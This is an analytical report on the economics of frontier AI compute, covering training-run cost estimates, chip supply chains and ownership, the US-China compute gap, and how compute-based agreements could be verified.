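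To compare these one-off costs with operating costs, Epoch AI converts them into a yearly charge that covers wear and the return investors expect. The charge is 24 per cent of the purchase price for servers and networking, and 13 per cent for buildings, which last longer. Adding operating costs brings the total to about $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt.

That total depends heavily on how long the computing equipment lasts. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost at about $13 billion if the owner replaces it after three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Electricity matters much less, costing about $590 million a year, or 7 per cent of the total, at 71 per cent of capacity, a PUE of 1.14 and 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

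### Three ways to price the same run

The cost of training Astra could mean the price of the hardware, the share of that price used up during the run, or the rent for the chips.

**Purchase price.** ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* prices nearly 2,200 Nvidia racks at just over $5.6 billion, or about $2.5 million each. At that rate, the 1,389 racks needed for 100,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion. Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt of server power, which includes all the computing hardware, gives $5.5 billion. Buildings and power equipment bring the total to about $8 billion.

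**Cost spread over the hardware's life.** The owner can use the chips for other work after the run, so this method charges the run only for the time it took. The cluster needs 209 megawatts of IT power, and 109 days is 0.30 of a year:

$8.5 million per megawatt × 209 × 0.30 ≈ $530 million

If the equipment lasted only three years, the cost would be about $810 million. If it lasted seven, it would be about $440 million.

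Renting 100,000 chips for 2,616 hours takes 261.6 million chip-hours, priced according to the contract. A GB200 cost about $3.30 an hour on a long contract in 2025, so the run would cost about $860 million at that rate. Prices have since risen. Tunguz, a venture investor, notes that one index of short-term prices for the B200, a closely related chip, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in about six weeks in spring 2026. Akash Network, which runs a computing marketplace, gives a median on-demand price of $6.22 for August.

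| Method | Price | Cost of 109 days on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the computing hardware | $30 billion per gigawatt of server power | $5.5 billion |
| Build and equip the whole site | $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power | $7.9 billion |
| Own the site, charged by time | $8.5 million per megawatt a year | $0.53 billion |
| Rent on a long contract (2025) | $3.30 per chip-hour | $0.86 billion |
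| Rent B200s on demand (August 2026) | $6.22 per chip-hour | $1.6 billion |
| Rent at the price Google agreed with SpaceX | $11.50 per chip-hour | $3.0 billion |
| Electricity alone | 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.05 billion |

The highest figure is 15 times the cost of owning the site for the length of the run. OpenAI rents most of its computing on long contracts, so the run itself most plausibly cost about $0.9 billion, though the prices it pays are private.

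Published rental prices are a poor guide to what a large developer pays. IntuitionLabs, a technology company, lists GB200 racks at $10.50 to $27 per GPU-hour. At $27, renting the chips for 109 days would cost $7.1 billion, more than buying all the computing hardware.

Averages can also mix very different products. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $5.45 an hour for the newest chips in November 2026, but that group includes the RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes an index based on surveys of cloud companies and their customers, with separate prices for contracts of up to five years. Such an index should be closer to what developers pay than advertised prices are.

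### How costs have grown

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covers 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The cost of the final training run, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run, had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent range of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud rental prices grew at almost the same rate but were about twice as high.

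For GPT-4, they estimated that the hardware cost $800 million to buy, but the run itself cost only $40 million. They assumed that chips lose value because better ones keep appearing, at about 32 per cent a year in their simplified formula. If GPT-4's A100s had been on the market for two years when training began, they had kept about 52 per cent of their value. For a run of 95 days, or 0.26 of a year:

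$800 million × 0.52 × 0.26 × 0.32 ≈ $35 million

Electricity would account for most of the remaining $5 million.

The same method gives about $435 million for Astra, if its hardware cost $5.5 billion and had been on the market for a year. That is 11 times GPT-4's cost, which means costs grew 2.0 times a year, at the bottom of the range Cottier and colleagues found. Their central trend would have reached about $840 million by Astra's release, and they projected a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027. If Astra's training took 180 days, its cost would rise to about $720 million and the growth rate to 2.3 times a year, so growth may look slower only because the estimate assumes too short a training run.

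On average, AI chips made up 44 per cent of the cost of the final runs. Other server parts and the makers' profit on them made up 29 per cent, networking 17 per cent and electricity 9 per cent. High-bandwidth memory rose from 52 per cent of AI chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63 per cent by May 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Research staff, including their shares in the company, accounted for 29 to 49 per cent, hardware for 47 to 64 per cent and energy for 2 to 6 per cent. Epoch AI has since published how three companies divided all their spending:

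| Share of spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

These figures cover whole companies, so they include serving and marketing. Counting only staff and research computing makes them more comparable to the older estimates. Staff then account for 25 per cent at MiniMax, 28 per cent at Z.ai and at most 41 per cent at Anthropic. The two Chinese companies are just below the 2024 range, even though their staff figures include people who don't do research.

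### Why the final run is only part of the cost

Cottier and colleagues assumed that experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning raised total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Later evidence suggests this range was too low. Final runs used 10 to 23 per cent of research computing budgets at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, which implies a total of about 4 to 10 times the final run.

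At those ratios, a final run costing $860 million would come on top of $4 billion to $9 billion in spending on research computing. Some of that research also helps later models, so counting all of it toward Astra would overstate the model's cost. These figures exclude salaries and training data.

The developer also has to reserve the cluster for longer than the training run. Cloud companies offer their lowest prices on multi-year contracts. Renting 100,000 chips for three years at $3.30 an hour each would cost $8.7 billion, ten times the rent for the 109 days of training. The developer can use the chips for other work during the rest of the contract, but it has to be able to pay for the full term.

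The best-known training cost that people misread is DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this cost for the official training by pricing 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each. Like the chip-hour total, it excludes experiments. DeepSeek also needed access to its cluster of 2,048 H800s. ChinaTalk gives a price of about $450,000 for a server with eight H200s, a later chip of the same generation. At that price, the 256 servers needed for 2,048 chips would cost about $115 million, or about 20 times DeepSeek's figure.

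The $5.576 million is still a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the training on rented chips, for someone who already had the data and the method. Denain and Wu likewise say that a competitor that learns what works could match a frontier model for a fraction of the original cost.

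## Who owns and controls the chips

Control of an AI chip is split among the companies that design, make, own and use it. Nvidia designed the chips that trained GPT-6 Astra, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made their processors, and OpenAI rents nearly all its chips from cloud companies. An Nvidia chip that OpenAI rents counts towards Nvidia's share of design, TSMC's share of manufacture, the cloud company's share of ownership and OpenAI's share of use. A claim that one company controls some percentage of AI computing therefore means little unless the type of share is given. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the largest share of each type around the end of 2025.

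| | Largest holder | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | over 60% of AI computing power |
| Manufacture | TSMC | about 90% of advanced processor production |
| Ownership | Google | about 25% of AI computing power |
| Use | OpenAI | 10 to 15% of operating AI computing power |

### Design and manufacture

Nvidia's share of new chips is similar to its share of the existing stock. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives the computing power that five designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025:

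| | H100e shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

The shares are slightly too high because the total leaves out smaller designers.

Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, so they and their cloud customers, such as Anthropic, rely less on Nvidia. They still depend on TSMC, which makes processors for all the American designers in the table. TSMC also controls nearly all the capacity for CoWoS, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. This packaging method places a processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Only three companies make HBM in large amounts: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

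Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor production. Most of the other processors went into products such as phones and PCs. An AI company could get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but it couldn't get more packaging or HBM that way, because AI companies were already buying nearly all of both.

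Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, and memory after that. Processor production could become a more serious limit as Nvidia's Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

Companies that order early have an advantage in a shortage. According to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, the market research firm TrendForce found that Nvidia saw the shortage coming and reserved large amounts of processor production, packaging and memory. Google was slower to secure some components and ran short, even though it had its own chip design and strong demand.

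### The memory shortage

By May 2026 all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. The four American designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

The shortage also affects people who buy phones and computers, because the same three companies make much of the ordinary memory in those devices. HBM takes about three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory, according to *AI Manufacturing Constraint 2026*, an article from the market-data vendor Enki AI. If that ratio applies per gigabyte, the HBM in 100,000 Blackwell chips takes the place of about 56 million gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 7 million phones with 8 gigabytes each. Enki AI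 also reports that SK Hynix and Micron have already shifted production to HBM, which leaves less ordinary memory for phone and computer makers.

### Owners and users

Five American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 5 million H100 equivalents, mostly TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

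Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* may list a technology company as the owner of chips even if outside investors own part of them or lenders hold them as collateral.

Much of this hardware does not run frontier models. Google rents many of its chips to other companies, and Meta uses many of its own to choose the posts and advertisements people see. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the AI computing power operating at the end of 2025. The five leading developers together probably used less than half.

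The percentages depend on how many of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by then were running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two. The next table compares both totals with Epoch AI's estimates for each developer, published in September.

| | H100e used (millions) | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
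| OpenAI | 1.74 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 4% | 5% |
| Total | 6.13 | 38% | 51% |

The total reaches half only with the longer delay. The total is uncertain because the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta could each be about 60 per cent too low. Other users probably include smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and researchers in fields such as biology.

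The leading developers' share is growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI illustrates what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 per cent between them and both rates continued:

combined share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The two companies would have 40 per cent after about two and a half years and 80 per cent after about five. Their computing power could then grow little faster than the world's stock of chips. For them to keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

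### What renting means

OpenAI rents chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reportedly uses mostly long-term contracts, so the same chips stay in its fleet for years. The developer decides which models to train and run while a contract lasts, but the cloud company decides where to build data centers, which chips to order and how much to charge for additional capacity.

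Some cloud companies also compete with their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic while training its own Gemini models. SpaceXAI develops Grok, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 site. When chips are scarce, these companies have to choose between using them for their own models and renting them to a competitor.

The cloud companies depend on the developers too. A company that builds a huge data centre for one tenant needs that tenant to keep paying. OpenAI and Anthropic have also added suppliers, which makes it harder for any one supplier to dictate the terms of a deal.

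Developers that rent hardware avoid the purchase price but are exposed to price rises when they expand. Rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs that year, so it may come to own more of its hardware.

### The United States and China

The five American hyperscalers own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned about 1 million of the world's 20 million H100e, less than OpenAI alone used.

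Other estimates of the American advantage are lower. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at 9 to 1, and Dan Wang puts it at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The estimates may differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips, although it cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024.

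Epoch AI also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which probably matter more. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts these at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure roughly equals the total that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these equal 81,000 H100e, about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. The 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or 3 to 13 per cent of Colossus 2.

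Cottier and Bye estimated each building's power from its cooling equipment, as Epoch AI did for Colossus 2. Coloured smears on some satellite images indicated that the fans were turning and the building was therefore in use. Cottier and Bye assumed that each building contained the chips Huawei was selling about four months before the building opened.

Horinger is closer to Colossus 2 in electrical power than in computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts of IT power for the site, 18 per cent of Colossus 2's 946. Horinger provides about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with almost 1,200 at Colossus 2, because Huawei's chips are less efficient.

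Comparing Colossus 2 with Horinger is a poor way to compare the two countries. Colossus 2 is the largest site in the world by computing capacity, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between typical sites. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, which had used only about 11 per cent of the 910C chips Huawei had sold. The comparison also excludes the computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

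By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs. Together these come to about 0.9 million H100 equivalents, less than the 1.1 million at Colossus 2 alone.

China is short mainly of chips, not buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 gigawatts in the United States, only 2.3 times as much. This comparison is uncertain because published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15.

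A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is one reason Huawei can't easily make more chips. Chinese customers bought an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM from Samsung in December 2024, before new American export controls blocked further sales. Epoch AI projects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies could supply, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

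H100-equivalents probably overstate what Chinese chips can do in practice, because they measure peak speed. Epoch AI describes the software for these chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

### Whether hardware is a lasting barrier

Hardware costs make it hard for a new company to compete at the frontier. A cluster like the one that trained Astra would cost about $8 billion to build, or $8.7 billion to rent for three years. A newcomer would also have to find the chips while larger customers have much of the supply reserved.

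Experiments raise the cost further. A final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million, but at the three companies with available figures, final runs took only 10 to 23 per cent of the research computing budget. At those shares, a developer would need to spend $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion on research computing to produce such a model.

Experiments also help developers find better algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress to better algorithms and counts compute for experiments as one of the inputs to developing them. Parrack adds that as AI models take over more of the research, a developer with more chips can also run more of these models.

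The strongest evidence that hardware is a weak barrier is Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, about 29,000 H100s could complete a training run of that size in 100 days. Horinger could complete it in 36 days at the same utilisation, or 72 days at half that utilisation. Horinger is small compared with Colossus 2, but its size would not prevent a Chinese developer from training such a model there.

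Chinese developers may already be training large models on domestic chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses whether that claim is plausible.

The compute needed for a given level of ability is also falling. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 cut it to about a third. A model as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5.0, which he supposes took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would then take about 10²⁶. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance had also fallen, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level.

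Companies that can't afford to train a leading model can download one that is nearly as good. Chinese developers have released strong open-weight models, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, and Wang estimates that American labs are only six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones.

A large fleet doesn't guarantee a leading model either. At the end of 2025 Meta's AI laboratory had almost as much computing power as Anthropic, by Epoch AI's central estimates, but in May 2026 Meta was still trying to catch up with the frontier.

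A lack of chips is therefore a bigger obstacle to leading than to catching up. Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100e when it was developing these models, so the modest size of the models' final training runs doesn't show that a small company could have discovered the same methods. Once other companies know what works, they can reach a similar level with far fewer chips, but they would still need a large fleet to serve hundreds of millions of users.

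The lead has recently been measured in months, but it could grow if AI models speed up research most at the companies with the most chips. It could also shrink if better methods spread quickly. The evidence doesn't show which effect will be stronger.

### Rules and agreements that count compute

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would need to check that everyone was complying. Chips are easier to track than algorithms, which anyone can copy. TSMC makes most of the processors, three companies make the HBM, and large data centres have power and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Five companies own most of the chips, so inspectors could cover much of the world's supply by visiting a few owners.

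Inspectors would also need to know who was renting the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs "know your customer" rules, or something similar, to find out how Chinese companies use computing power. Such rules would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

Small clusters are harder to find. The number of chips needed for a training run depends on how long the developer is willing to wait. A run lasting one year on H100s, at 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, would need:

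| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s | IT power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 116 |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 12 |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 1.2 |

Eight thousand H100s account for about 0.04 per cent of the computing power that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. A 12-megawatt site would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary data centres than one like Colossus 2.

Anthropic's statement raised doubts about compute-based agreements in December 2026. backslashN called it "really bad news" for most of them and cited Plan A, a proposal to pause AI development and require developers to publish advances in algorithms. Publication was thought to be safe if inspectors monitored every cluster large enough to use the advances. If a few thousand chips are enough to use them, some of those clusters could escape notice.

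Publishing the algorithms would also reduce the compute a secret project needed. The project could skip many of the experiments that take up most of a leading developer's research compute, and use its chips for the final training run.

Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so the pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that the outcome depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If they need well over 10²⁶ FLOP even with the newest methods, inspectors would have a better chance of finding the clusters involved.

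Any fixed limit on training compute would weaken as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to drop to 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years to restrict the same ability. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about that much compute and used 2,048 chips. Inspectors would have to monitor many more sites each time the limit fell.

Counting a country's total chips would remain useful even if limits on individual training runs failed. A secret cluster of 8,000 chips might train a capable model, but it could run far fewer copies of it than a fleet of a million chips could. Parrack emphasises the advantage of having more chips, since they mean more AI workers in the economy and, if needed, the military.

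Parrack argues that the United States has a large enough lead in total computing power to slow down. He considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. At the end of 2025, a Chinese pool would have had about a million H100e, fewer than OpenAI used. With the million that Chinese companies rented abroad in 2026, the pool would have been larger than any American developer's fleet at the end of 2025, but those fleets have grown since.

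Compute limits could also work alongside tests of what models can do. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish recommends that rules consider a model's capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research, according to IT之家. He said a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP on its own had failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He also expects AI to speed up progress by doing more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger.

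Pre-training loss measures ability more directly than compute does, but, as Kaplan points out, limits based on it would miss what a model learns in reinforcement learning. To check either loss or capabilities, inspectors would need access to the models themselves, including unreleased ones, because they could not determine either from satellite images or chip sales.
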